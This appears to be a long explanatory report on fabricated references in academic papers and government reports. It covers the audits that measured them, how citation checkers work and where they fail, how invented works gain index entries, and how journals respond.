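| Can it name the affected papers? | No | Yes |

Topaz's total is best read as a minimum. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true number, but its baseline gives it a wider margin of error.

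### The *Nature* analysis

A smaller study, which *Nature* published in April 2026, also suggests that the *Lancet* audit missed a lot. Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI to examine more than 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn at random from five large publishers. Grounded AI's tool ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand.

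Of these, 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. In another 22, the suspicious references turned out to be genuine. The reporters could not reach a conclusion about the remaining 13, some of which cited regional journals in languages other than English.

If 65 in 4,000 is typical, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications from 2025 contain an invalid reference. With only 65 cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be between about 85,000 and 140,000. The reporters did not check the few hundred other publications that the tool flagged as carrying some risk, so the share in the sample was probably higher. The sample also left out smaller publishers, which have fewer resources for checking references.

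The result means about 1.6% of publications were affected, roughly seven times the *Lancet* audit's rate for 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the *Nature* sample covered all subjects and included books and conference papers. But the reporters also looked at references without identifiers, which would lead to a higher rate if many invented references lack them.

### Objections to the *Lancet* audit

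Ella Flemyng leads editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. She called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods. The team had validated its approach on 500 records. Flemyng wanted to know how the team had designed the AI system and corrected its errors, and whether others could reproduce the results.

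In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz says that the core of the method is a yes-or-no check against four databases with more than 250 million works, not a judgment by AI. This answers part of Flemyng's concern, since anyone can repeat a search for a title. But the references went through several filters before that search, including one that used a language model. If the filters discarded fabricated references by mistake, the search could not detect them. Testing the filters on papers with known fabricated references would show how many they wrongly discard.

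Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the analysis simplistic because it treats all fabricated references alike. An invented reference in an introduction may not affect a study's results, but an invented trial in a review that combines the findings of many trials is effectively invented data.

Topaz agrees that the difference should affect how publishers respond. Topaz would retract a paper if the invented references are central to its conclusions, but prefers a correction if there are one or two incidental ones. The audit does not show how many papers belong in each group. The number of fabricated references is a poor guide to which group a paper belongs in, because a single invented trial can do more damage than several invented background sources.

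Hosseini also thinks invented references are a small, visible part of a larger problem, because AI tools can cite real papers inaccurately or selectively, which is much harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues likewise think that citing real papers for claims they do not make is more common than inventing references. Neither audit could measure such miscitations, since both checked only whether the cited works exist.

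### Language models and other causes

Neither audit proves that a language model wrote any particular reference. Topaz's team says the causes could also include deliberate misconduct, changes in journal indexing and paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of fraudulent or poor-quality papers.

Non-existent references are also older than chatbots. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay traces one to papers dated 2019 and 2021. Cases like this are part of the baseline that Zhao and colleagues subtract, so they do not explain the later rise.

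There is strong but indirect evidence that language models caused most of that rise. The rise appeared in all four collections after chatbots came into wide use, even though the researchers had extracted the references in different ways. On arXiv, papers whose abstracts had more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references. The same was true of whole subfields, with a correlation of 0.44, so AI use statistically accounts for about a fifth of the variation between them. Other differences, such as how carefully each field checks its references, could account for the rest.

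The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Topaz's team notes that a biomedical paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. That delay would explain the timing if most authors adopted AI tools in late 2023, but it does not explain why preprints, which appear soon after submission, followed a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the turning point came when AI tools began to search the literature and generate citations automatically, which would affect both preprints and journal papers.

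Paper mills probably contributed as well. Topaz's team found two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers had 15 fabricated references between them, on subjects as unrelated as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria. Zhao and colleagues take the thin spread of fabricated references across papers as evidence that a few bad actors aren't behind the problem. These 11 papers weaken that argument, because they looked like the work of a paper mill but averaged fewer than two fabricated references each.

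Paper mills can also use language models, so the two explanations overlap. Topaz told Lin that there is no single cause, because AI makes references easy to invent and weak checks at journals let them through, whoever wrote the paper.

### Correction or retraction

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argued in a commentary alongside the *Lancet* letter that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. They reason that authors take responsibility for a whole paper, and that retractions would make others check their references. David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on what the reference supports.

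The choice of rule matters because 91% of the affected papers in the audit had only one or two fabricated references. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would require retracting all of them. Topaz believes many of these cases are honest mistakes by authors who did not check a tool's output, and would correct the papers where the fabricated references are incidental.

Publishers' policies also differ. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated citations, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. The open-access publisher PLOS does not automatically treat fabricated references as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent, which PLOS leaves to the authors' institutions to determine.

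### Counts from computer science and later in 2026

Several groups have counted invented references in computer science, where researchers use language models heavily. One analysis of nearly 18,000 papers from three conferences found a potentially hallucinated citation in 2.6% of the 2025 papers, up from about 0.3% in 2024. GhostCite, a study of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025, found invalid or fabricated citations in 1.07% of them. This figure is lower partly because it includes years before chatbots were widely used. In the study's survey of 97 researchers, 41.5% said they copied reference entries without checking them.

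In 2026, ACL, a leading conference on language technology, found citations to non-existent literature in more than 100 papers it had already accepted, according to Badalova and Mayr.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers after checking 464 candidates by hand. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's main conferences, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. The count includes a reference with a real title and the correct venue but entirely wrong authors, an error both large audits would have missed.

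Newer language models still fabricate references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained a fabricated reference and 31.8% were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models but answered only about half the time.

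The references that the models invented rarely matched fabricated references already in the literature. A list of known fabricated references would therefore catch few new ones, so journals need to look up every reference in a submission.

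## Checking reference lists: the NeurIPS 2025 papers

Checking every reference in a large conference's papers by hand would take too long, so several companies and research groups have built software to do it. GPTZero, which sells one of these tools, used it to scan 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference on artificial intelligence. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 "hallucinated citations" from 53 of those papers. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper.

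GPTZero also used the analysis to promote its new checker, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. But the list notes what is wrong with each citation, so anyone can repeat the checks. The company reports finding hundreds of such citations, so the list is only a selection, and the 53 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned, are a minimum.

GPTZero's category includes faulty citations of real papers as well as fabricated references. One entry cites a real paper about testing language models' reasoning but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone who was not involved and names the wrong conference.

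### What the citations looked like

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted the 100 citations by their most obvious fault. In 66, every detail was false. Another 27 mixed real and false details. Four had a real identifier that led to a different paper. Two had unfilled placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title that matched no paper.

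Ansari also gave every citation a second category, and concludes that all 100 combined several faults. Requiring two categories guaranteed that result. The second categories still add 29 citations whose identifiers led to the wrong paper, bringing the total to 33. The proportions are approximate because some categories overlap and one person did all the sorting.

The table breaks down a citation from a paper on measuring how uncertain a language model is. That paper contained 13 of the 100 citations, more than any other.

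| Field | In the citation | What a lookup shows |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Alex Wang, Rishi Bommasani, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Song, Zhilin Zhang | The first three are the names of well-known AI researchers, but this group did not write such a paper |
| Title | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks" | No paper has this title, although EFL is the name of a real method |
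| Identifier | An arXiv number that begins with 2107 | The number leads to a paper with a different title and different authors |
| Year | 2021 | The year agrees with the identifier, because 2107 stands for July 2021 |

Each field passes a quick check on its own. The names are familiar, the title suits the subject, the link works and the year fits the link. A reader can find the problem in seconds by comparing the title with the linked page.

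Other citations combine two real papers. One credits DeepFM, a method for predicting what people will click on, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba at a 2015 conference. The names, conference and year belong to the paper on Adam, a popular method for training neural networks. A language model could have made this error, but so could a person who copied the entry for Adam and changed only the title.

Ansari traces another false citation to the first version of an earlier preprint, and suggests that a language model learned it from there. A simpler possible explanation is that the authors reused their own reference list. Both papers present a method called NFL-BA, so the NeurIPS paper is probably a later version of the preprint.

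### Why reviewers missed them

Ansari argues that busy reviewers rely on shortcuts, checking whether a title sounds right, the link works and the authors are familiar. Many of the false citations pass all three tests. This explanation is plausible, but Ansari inferred it from the citations, and nobody observed the reviewers or asked them what they had checked.

Some of the false citations contained obvious placeholders. One paper had two citations to work by "Firstname Lastname", and the paper with 13 false citations had three arXiv numbers that ended in "XXXX". Anyone who read those reference lists would have noticed, so most reviewers probably did not read them. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, which left reviewers little time for such checks. Authors may also have added some of the citations after the review, when they prepared their final versions.

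### Scans of two other fields

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from ACL and two related conferences, NAACL and EMNLP, from 2024 and 2025. Their program extracted 741,656 references, kept those that mentioned an ACL conference or arXiv, and searched four databases for their titles. It found no match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers.

The researchers then checked these papers by hand. They called a reference hallucinated if they could not find the cited work, or if the closest work differed in at least two important details. They found at least one such reference in 295 papers, nearly all from 2025. The other 90% of flagged papers had only false alarms.

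| Unmatched references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed hallucinated reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| 5 or more | 49 | 42 (86%) |

Software seldom misreads several references in the same paper, so several flags together are much stronger evidence than one. But 199 of the 295 affected papers had only one or two flags, so a conference that investigated only papers with three or more would miss about two thirds of the cases.

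The computing education study, *Testing Our Foundations*, examined 828 references whose titles matched a paper in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, but whose authors did not seem to match. Many were false alarms. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the library's copy of it was wrong. One copy, for instance, had turned the surname Chesñevar into "Ches nevar". Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 cited committee reports, whose authors people list in many different ways. A further 225 had errors in the author list, mostly missing names.

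The researchers eventually confirmed 30 references as hallucinated. Thirteen were complete inventions, and the other 17 had a real title with at least one false author. Like the two large audits, the ACL scan would have passed most references with a real title. Each scan detects the errors its first filter is designed to catch, so the mix of errors in one study doesn't reliably show which kind is most common.

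### How a checker works

Most checkers extract the references from a file, split each one into fields such as author and title, search for the work, and compare the fields with the search results. A person then looks at the doubtful cases.

The first step can lose references altogether. Sakai and colleagues found that GROBID, a popular program for reading papers, sometimes extracted only about ten references from a paper with 50 because it failed to continue onto the next page. The checker gives no warning about references that were never extracted.

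Splitting a reference into fields is difficult because journals arrange them differently. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) compared several ways of doing this for their checker, CiteTracer. A parser with fixed rules got the authors right in 85.6% of references, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%. Also giving the model an image of the printed reference raised the accuracy for identifiers from 93.1% to 96.5%. But a language model can invent details at this stage, and the checker then compares something the author never wrote with the databases.

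Checkers can skip both steps if authors submit a BibTeX file, in which each reference already has labelled fields. But the file may differ from the printed list, so someone has to check that they match.

CiteTracer first looks for a reference among those it has already verified. If the reference is not there, CiteTracer follows any link the reference contains, then queries eight scholarly databases, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as it has confirmed the reference. Querying many databases reduces the risk of missing a real work, but databases limit how many requests they accept, so some searches fail when the checker sends too many. A search can also wrongly confirm an invented work, because some scholarly indexes already contain entries for such works.

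Sakai and colleagues counted two titles as a match if their similarity score, 1 − *d*/*L*, was 0.9 or more. Here *d* is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, and *L* is the length of the longer title. This rule can match titles of different papers. "Deep learning for protein folding" and "Deep learning for protein binding" differ in three of 33 characters and score 0.91, so the program would treat them as the same paper.

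A real reference can fail the same test. One ACL paper cited "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", a title that the database Semantic Scholar had cut short. The full title ends with "language generation tasks" and has 86 characters instead of 60. The score is 1 − 26/86 = 0.70, so the program would report the reference as unmatched. Raising the threshold would separate the two protein papers but cause more false alarms like this one.

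Names cause similar trouble because authors abbreviate them, spell them differently in another alphabet or change them legally. In a small test, Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through a checker, which marked seven as particularly suspicious. All seven referred to real works but had problems such as missing DOIs, a wrong first author and the title of a different version.

Some checkers have a third verdict for cases like these. CiteTracer labels a reference "potential" if, for example, the author's name could be a nickname or no database records the page numbers. It uses separate language-model prompts to judge references that look real, doubtful or false. When Li and colleagues replaced the separate prompts with one general prompt, its score for doubtful references fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

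### Wrong DOIs on invented and real works

Checking only the DOI is unreliable, even if it seems quicker, because an invented reference can have a working DOI and a real one can have a broken DOI. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, 2025) checked all 176 references in six literature reviews on mental health that GPT-4o wrote for the study. The model had invented 35 of the works and supplied DOIs for 33 of them. Of these DOIs, 21 led to unrelated articles and 12 did not resolve.

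A checker that only tested whether each DOI resolved would therefore have passed 64% of the invented works that had one.

Comparing titles would catch these, but a mismatch does not prove that the work is invented. Of the 135 DOIs in references to real works, 51 were wrong. Those references made up 61% of the 84 with a bad DOI. A checker should search for the title when a DOI is bad, as the *Lancet* audit did.

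Invented references made up 6% of the references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, both of which have smaller literatures. Reviewers may be less likely to know the literature on such subjects, so checking references matters more there.

### Tests of current tools

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr tested five freely available checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong DOIs, mismatched authors and works they could not verify.

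| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem reference but flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problem references. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document, so the ranking could easily change with other papers. The high false-alarm rate is harder to dismiss because all five tools had it.

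Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, ran a larger test with 2,889 real and 467 false references from manuscripts and scholarly websites. GPTZero's tool caught 338 of the false references (72%) but also flagged 1,358 of the real ones (47%). The researchers' own checker caught 444 false references and flagged 149 real ones.

Shi and colleagues also built an artificial test from clean database entries, some of which they altered. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in that test, but it flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references in the papers' own reference lists. GPTZero wrongly flagged 17% of real references in the artificial test and 47% in the papers. Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial test is realistic because GPTZero detected the same share of false references in both. But that comparison leaves out the real references, where the results differed. A checker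 that does well on clean entries can wrongly flag far more real references in actual reference lists.

GPTZero's false alarm rate must have been much lower when it screened submissions to ICLR 2026, another AI conference. Naddaf and Quill report that it flagged 9,000 of more than 700,000 citations for manual checks, so it wrongly flagged at most about 1.3%. The company may have used a stricter threshold or filtered out minor discrepancies first. A checker's accuracy rate depends on what its users count as a flag.

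CiteTracer's developers tested whether it could detect which part of a reference was wrong. They changed one field at a time in real references and gave CiteTracer the BibTeX entries. The table shows how often CiteTracer and three chatbots correctly identified the problem.

| Altered field | CiteTracer (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 100.0 | 90.5 | 75.0 | 19.5 |
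| Authors | 99.0 | 88.9 | 54.5 | 25.8 |
| Conference or journal | 99.5 | 92.4 | 94.9 | 53.3 |
| Year | 95.4 | 98.5 | 94.9 | 69.7 |
| DOI or arXiv number | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 | 47.0 |
| Pages, volume, publisher or place | 100.0 | 94.0 | 89.8 | 19.3 |

CiteTracer correctly diagnosed 97.1% of the 2,450 entries. It labeled 34 of 1,023 real references (3.3%) as hallucinated. When it read the references from a PDF, that rose to 69 of 1,015 (6.8%), which is a good reason for conferences to ask for BibTeX files.

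CiteTracer did just as well on fabricated references found in rejected conference papers, labelling 929 of 957 as hallucinated and the other 28 as doubtful. These may be easier to catch than the artificial ones because they averaged more than two errors each. This second test included no valid references, so it gives no false alarm rate. CiteTracer's developers also designed the test and its categories, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

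Hallucinator caught 29 of 33 problem references in Badalova and Mayr's test, but only 283 of 1,156 altered BibTeX entries in Li and colleagues' test. It judges references by title and author, while many of the altered entries had a wrong year, venue or page number. Missing a wrong page number matters little for a conference that checks only whether a work exists.

### Why most flags can be wrong

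Even a very accurate checker produces mostly false alarms if fabricated references are rare. Suppose 0.3% of 100,000 references are fabricated, close to the rates that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv and PubMed Central. Suppose also that the checker catches 95% of fabricated references (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of real ones (its specificity).

The checker catches 285 of the 300 fabricated references. It also flags 997 of the 99,700 real references (1%), so only 285 of its 1,282 flags, about 22%, are correct.

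The next table varies only the share of real references that the checker wrongly flags. The rate in the last row is close to the lowest false alarm rate in the July comparison.

| Real references wrongly flagged | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 285 | 74% |
| 1% | 997 | 285 | 22% |
| 5% | 4,985 | 285 | 5% |
| 28% | 27,916 | 285 | 1% |

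The share of correct flags in a published test can therefore be misleading. In the manuscript test by Shi and colleagues, where 14% of the references were false, 75% of their checker's flags were right. If only 0.3% of the references had been false, about 5% of the flags would have been right at the same error rates.

A checker's flags are even less reliable for older papers, where fabricated references are rarer. Picazo-Sanchez and Ortiz-Martin (2026), in *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, found eight fabricated references among 127,063 in papers from 2023. At that rate, fewer than one in 100 flags from a checker with 99% specificity would be correct.

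A checker whose flags are mostly wrong can still save a lot of work. If each reference takes five minutes to check, a person needs about 107 hours for the 1,282 flags and more than 8,300 hours for all 100,000 references. But a flag doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated. At 99% specificity, a paper with 40 real references has a one in three chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.33), so a conference that automatically rejected flagged papers would reject about a third of such papers.

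### What conferences and journals do with flags

ICLR's chairs told Naddaf and Quill that around 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations and that they rejected any manuscript with hallucinated ones. Li and colleagues count 647 submissions that the chairs desk-rejected, or rejected without leaving the decision to reviewers, for fabricated references. They add that ICML, another AI conference, and ACM CCS, a computer security conference, have announced similar policies.

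NeurIPS also treats hallucinated citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance, according to Shmatko and colleagues. ACL 2026 ran its check on the final versions of accepted papers and issued a statement on desk-rejecting those with hallucinated references. At the *Review of International Political Economy*, the editor Alison Johnston does not let authors resubmit a paper that contained such a citation. The ACM may retract published papers over errors that AI introduced.

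arXiv's penalty applies to the authors as well as the paper. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Hallucinated references count as evidence, and so do a chatbot's comments left in the text. After the year is over, Tay explains, arXiv will take a banned author's papers only once a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

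The announcement, which FlowingData (2026) reproduces in part, cites arXiv's rule that every author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents. The ban could therefore affect people who never saw the reference list. Dietterich published the terms on X, not on a formal page of arXiv's website, so the details of who decides and how authors can appeal are less clear than they should be for such a serious penalty.

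One objection to the ban is in the title of Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*. Most non-existent citations already get past arXiv's moderators, so most offenders will probably not be caught. The ban may still make authors more careful, since a year without arXiv is a severe penalty for not checking a few references.

Sakai and colleagues oppose immediate penalties of any kind because authors can copy a false reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a language model. They found examples of such entries. They would give authors a checker to use before submission and let them correct published papers. Copied references also show a gap in arXiv's rule, which concerns unchecked output from language models. A false reference is good evidence that an author did not open the cited work, but it does not show where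 the reference came from.

### Authors who cite obscure works

False alarms are most likely for authors who cite works that databases cover poorly, such as local journals, old books and reports in languages other than English. Some of the 13 papers that Naddaf and Quill could not resolve cited regional journals of this kind. A historian with 20 such references could get several flags, which would look like strong evidence based on the pattern in the ACL papers. That inference depends on false alarms being scattered at random, but here they would have a common cause.

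Li and colleagues warn that wrong verdicts can damage authors' reputations, and recommend that a person check each flag before an editor acts on it. That person also needs a fair standard of proof, such as the one in *Testing Our Foundations*, which counted a reference as hallucinated only if the researchers could find no matching work and could show that some detail was false. One reference gave a starting page of 974 in a conference volume where no paper begins on that page. Editors can apply the same test by checking the contents of the cited volume, which are better evidence than an empty search result.

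When the volume is hard to find, the quickest solution is to ask the author. Conferences could send authors their flagged references before peer review begins, as Ansari recommends. Authors can usually supply a scan or library record of a rare source they have read, but can't do so if they copied an invented reference.

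## How invented references become entries in scholarly indexes

Some scholarly indexes list works they have never found, so a library or index record is weaker evidence than a scan that a work exists. Google Scholar, for instance, may create an entry for a title only because papers cite it. Such citation-only entries are useful for old books and reports that are not online. But an invented article can get one too, along with a citation count that makes it look established.

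### An invented article with 43 citations

In December 2025, an academic journal received a manuscript that cited one of its editors, the education researcher Ben Williamson, for a 2021 article called "Education governance and datafication". The reference gave a real journal, a volume and page numbers. Williamson (2026) explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that the article did not exist, although its subject and journal were plausible. A web search turned up a second version of the reference, dated 2022, with a co-author and a different journal.

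By then the article also had an entry in Google Scholar, where Tay found it with 43 citations. Such an entry can develop in four steps:

1. A paper prints the invented reference.
2. Google Scholar extracts the paper's reference list, tries to match each item to a document it holds, and finds nothing for this one. It creates an entry from the details in the reference.
3. A later author finds the entry, or copies the reference from the first paper, and cites the article without opening it.
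4. Google Scholar adds the new citation to the count, so the article looks more credible to the next person who finds it.

Google Scholar's entry for an invented reference has "CITATION" before the title, no abstract, and usually no link to a full text. Tay suspects that Google Scholar waits until several papers cite a title before creating an entry for it.

Chatbots can make the same mistake as the author in step 3. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the datafication article, it replied that the article existed and gave a link as proof. The link led to another journal's page, which only cited the article. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post exposing it, but its answer varied with the prompt.

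Google Scholar blocks most automated searches, so chatbots rarely see its entries directly. The details of an invented reference can still spread through reference managers and library systems. For example, some publishers' websites put a link beside each reference that opens a page in the reader's library catalogue. Even when the reference is invented, the page looks like an ordinary record and may include an option to order a copy of the article.

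### Copying and reinvention

Some of the 43 citations may have come separately from a language model rather than being copied from another paper.

Before chatbots, repeated mistakes were good evidence of copying. In 2003, Mikhail Simkin and Vwani Roychowdhury examined the citations of a famous physics paper and found 196 with misprints, but only 45 different misprints. Authors rarely make the same typing error independently, so most of the 196 misprints were probably copied. Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated that only about 20% of people who cite a paper have read it.

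That reasoning is less reliable for invented references, because a model can generate the same one for many users, just as it can repeat an invented package name. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of the datafication article. The study describes the article's many versions as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. It drew on 137 papers and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. If copying alone had spread the reference, far more of the versions should have been identical.

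The same study used AI to write ten essays on datafication and school governance. Of their references, 9.2% were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the nonexistent article. The model may have invented it again or found it online. Either way, models could keep citing the article even if Google Scholar removed its entry.

A model may not have invented the article. Google Scholar lists citing papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Both versions described above are dated 2021 or later, so a paper dated 2019 must either have cited another version or be misdated. Tay doubts the dates because the papers come from very poor sources.

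People can spread an invented reference without a model's help. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* (2017) describes "The art of writing a scientific article", a non-existent paper in a non-existent journal. The statistician Pieter Kroonenberg looked for it and found almost 400 citations to it in Web of Science, a subscription index much more selective than Google Scholar. According to Harzing's *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019), the publisher Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format their own. Harzing blames careless writing and quality control, and possibly a software fault, for its appearance in so many papers.

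### How indexes treat references that match nothing

| Index | What happens to an unmatched reference | Does the invented work get its own entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | It can become a citation-only entry | Yes |
| Crossref | It stays in the citing paper's record | No |
| OpenAlex | It does not appear among the paper's linked references | No |
| Semantic Scholar | It does not appear among the paper's linked references | No |
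| Scopus and Web of Science | It stays available through a separate search | Not in the main results |

Crossref registers DOIs and collects papers' reference lists from publishers. It keeps references that match nothing, as the large audit by Zhao and colleagues shows. They took all their data on SSRN papers from Crossref, and SSRN had the highest share of unmatched references of their four collections. A program that searches Crossref for a title therefore has to distinguish a registered work from an entry in another paper's reference list.

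The rows for OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar are based on Tay's observations of what the two indexes display. Tay adds that before an update called Walden, OpenAlex included only works it could match to a Crossref record. Even if an index includes only works for which a document exists, that document may be fake.

An index that leaves out unmatched references can still count an invented reference as a citation of a real paper if it accepts titles that are only roughly similar. Something like this probably happened with the dental journal's false citation of Guillaume Cabanac, because Google Scholar treated it in a notification as a citation of one of his real publications.

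An invented reference is harder to detect when it is falsely matched to a real paper than when it has a citation-only entry, because the match creates no suspicious record and only adds an extra citation to the real paper. However, the real paper's author may get a notification and recognise the mistake.

### Why an entry can mislead a checker

Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured the share of references that had no match in Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex and no document in Google Scholar, but whose titles Google Scholar could still find, either as a citation-only entry or in the text of another paper. That share rose steeply from 2024 in all four collections.

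Some of these works are real but not online, which is why the share was above zero even before 2023. Its sharp rise resembles the rise in fabricated references, so invented works most likely explain it.

This makes Google Scholar less useful for checking references. Google Scholar often indexes the paper that first prints an invented title, so a search for the title finds that paper. To avoid counting that match as confirmation, Zhao and colleagues required either a citation-only entry with at least three citations or the exact title in at least three records. The next table compares their rule with a looser and a stricter one.

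| Reference | Accept any mention | Require three mentions | Require the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented article that one paper cites | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Invented article that 43 papers cite | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Real printed report that one paper cites | Pass | Fail | Fail, unless somebody finds a copy |

The datafication article would easily pass the three-mention rule, so the audit leaves out the invented references that have spread furthest. Lowering the threshold to two mentions would let more invented references through, while raising it would flag more real but obscure works. Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise over time with a threshold of two, so the trend does not depend on the exact number.

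The *Lancet* audit may have the same weakness, because Google Scholar was one of the four databases it searched. If the program accepted citation-only entries, it would have treated any invented work with such an entry as real.

The problem also affects people who check by hand. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues examined more than 3,200 papers, mostly on AI in education, and found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. They were most surprised that some of these works seemed to exist in Google Scholar because other papers had cited them.

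The third rule is the safest for deciding whether to accept a reference, though not for accusing an author of inventing one. To apply it, a checker can ignore citation-only entries and accept only the document itself or a publisher's page for it.

### Systematic reviews and clinical guidelines

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a medical question and assesses them together. Clinical guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat patients, rely heavily on these reviews. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, warns in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) that a fictional study would weaken the reviews and guidelines that rely on it.

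The audit found fabricated references in published review articles, which is good evidence for the first link. But many review articles are informal summaries of a field, and an invented work cited in the introduction is less serious than an invented trial among the results.

An invented trial is unlikely to get into the results of a careful systematic review, because reviewers normally read the full text of each study and copy out numbers such as how many patients recovered. A citation-only entry has neither. The risk is greater if reviewers let a language model summarise the studies, because it could invent the numbers as well.

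Invented references could affect guidelines, but neither the audit nor Topaz's interviews identify a treatment recommendation that rests on one. Topaz told Bove that papers from paper mills have already entered systematic reviews that inform guidelines. Those papers are fraudulent, but they exist and contain data that a reviewer can extract, so their inclusion does not show that a non-existent study could reach guidelines the same way.

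An indirect route is more likely. A real paper supports a claim with an invented reference, and a guideline then cites that paper for the claim. Checking the guideline's own references would not reveal the problem, because they all exist. Somebody would have to check the references of the papers it cites, and Bove reports that there is no easy way to do this for work already published.

### Government reports

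The evidence is much stronger for policy documents. In May 2025, the White House released a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again Commission, which Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. chaired. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that seven of the report's more than 500 references were to studies that did not exist. One listed the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on adolescent anxiety that she had not written.

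The White House attributed the errors to formatting and published a corrected version. *The Washington Post* found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software produces. This is strong evidence that somebody used a chatbot to prepare at least part of the list.

The cause is less clear in a Canadian case. DigiconAsia reports that an education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, with 110 recommendations, cited articles and films that don't exist. Several of these sources, including the film "Schoolyard Games", matched made-up examples in style guides. Educators suspected a language model, which could have learned the examples from the guides. But a person could also have copied them, as the Elsevier reference shows.

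In both cases, invented references got through a government's review. Neither case shows that the references came from a scholarly index, and a chatbot could have supplied them directly. There is also no evidence that any of them changed a decision. The commission, for instance, could have reached its conclusions before looking for references.

### Training data

Zhao and colleagues suggest that future language models may learn today's invented references and repeat them, because developers train models on openly available papers. The audit did not test this. The two best-known examples of AI repeating scientific nonsense support different parts of the idea, but neither involves a reference that a model invented.

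"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless phrase that seems to have arisen when software digitised a 1959 article printed in two columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the other. It probably also arose through translation from Persian, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so the name of a common technique, scanning electron microscopy, could easily be mistranslated.

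In 2025, Aaron Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology gave several models passages from papers containing the phrase and asked them to continue the text. GPT-3 and later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. This is good evidence that the error had entered the training data and persisted through several generations of models.

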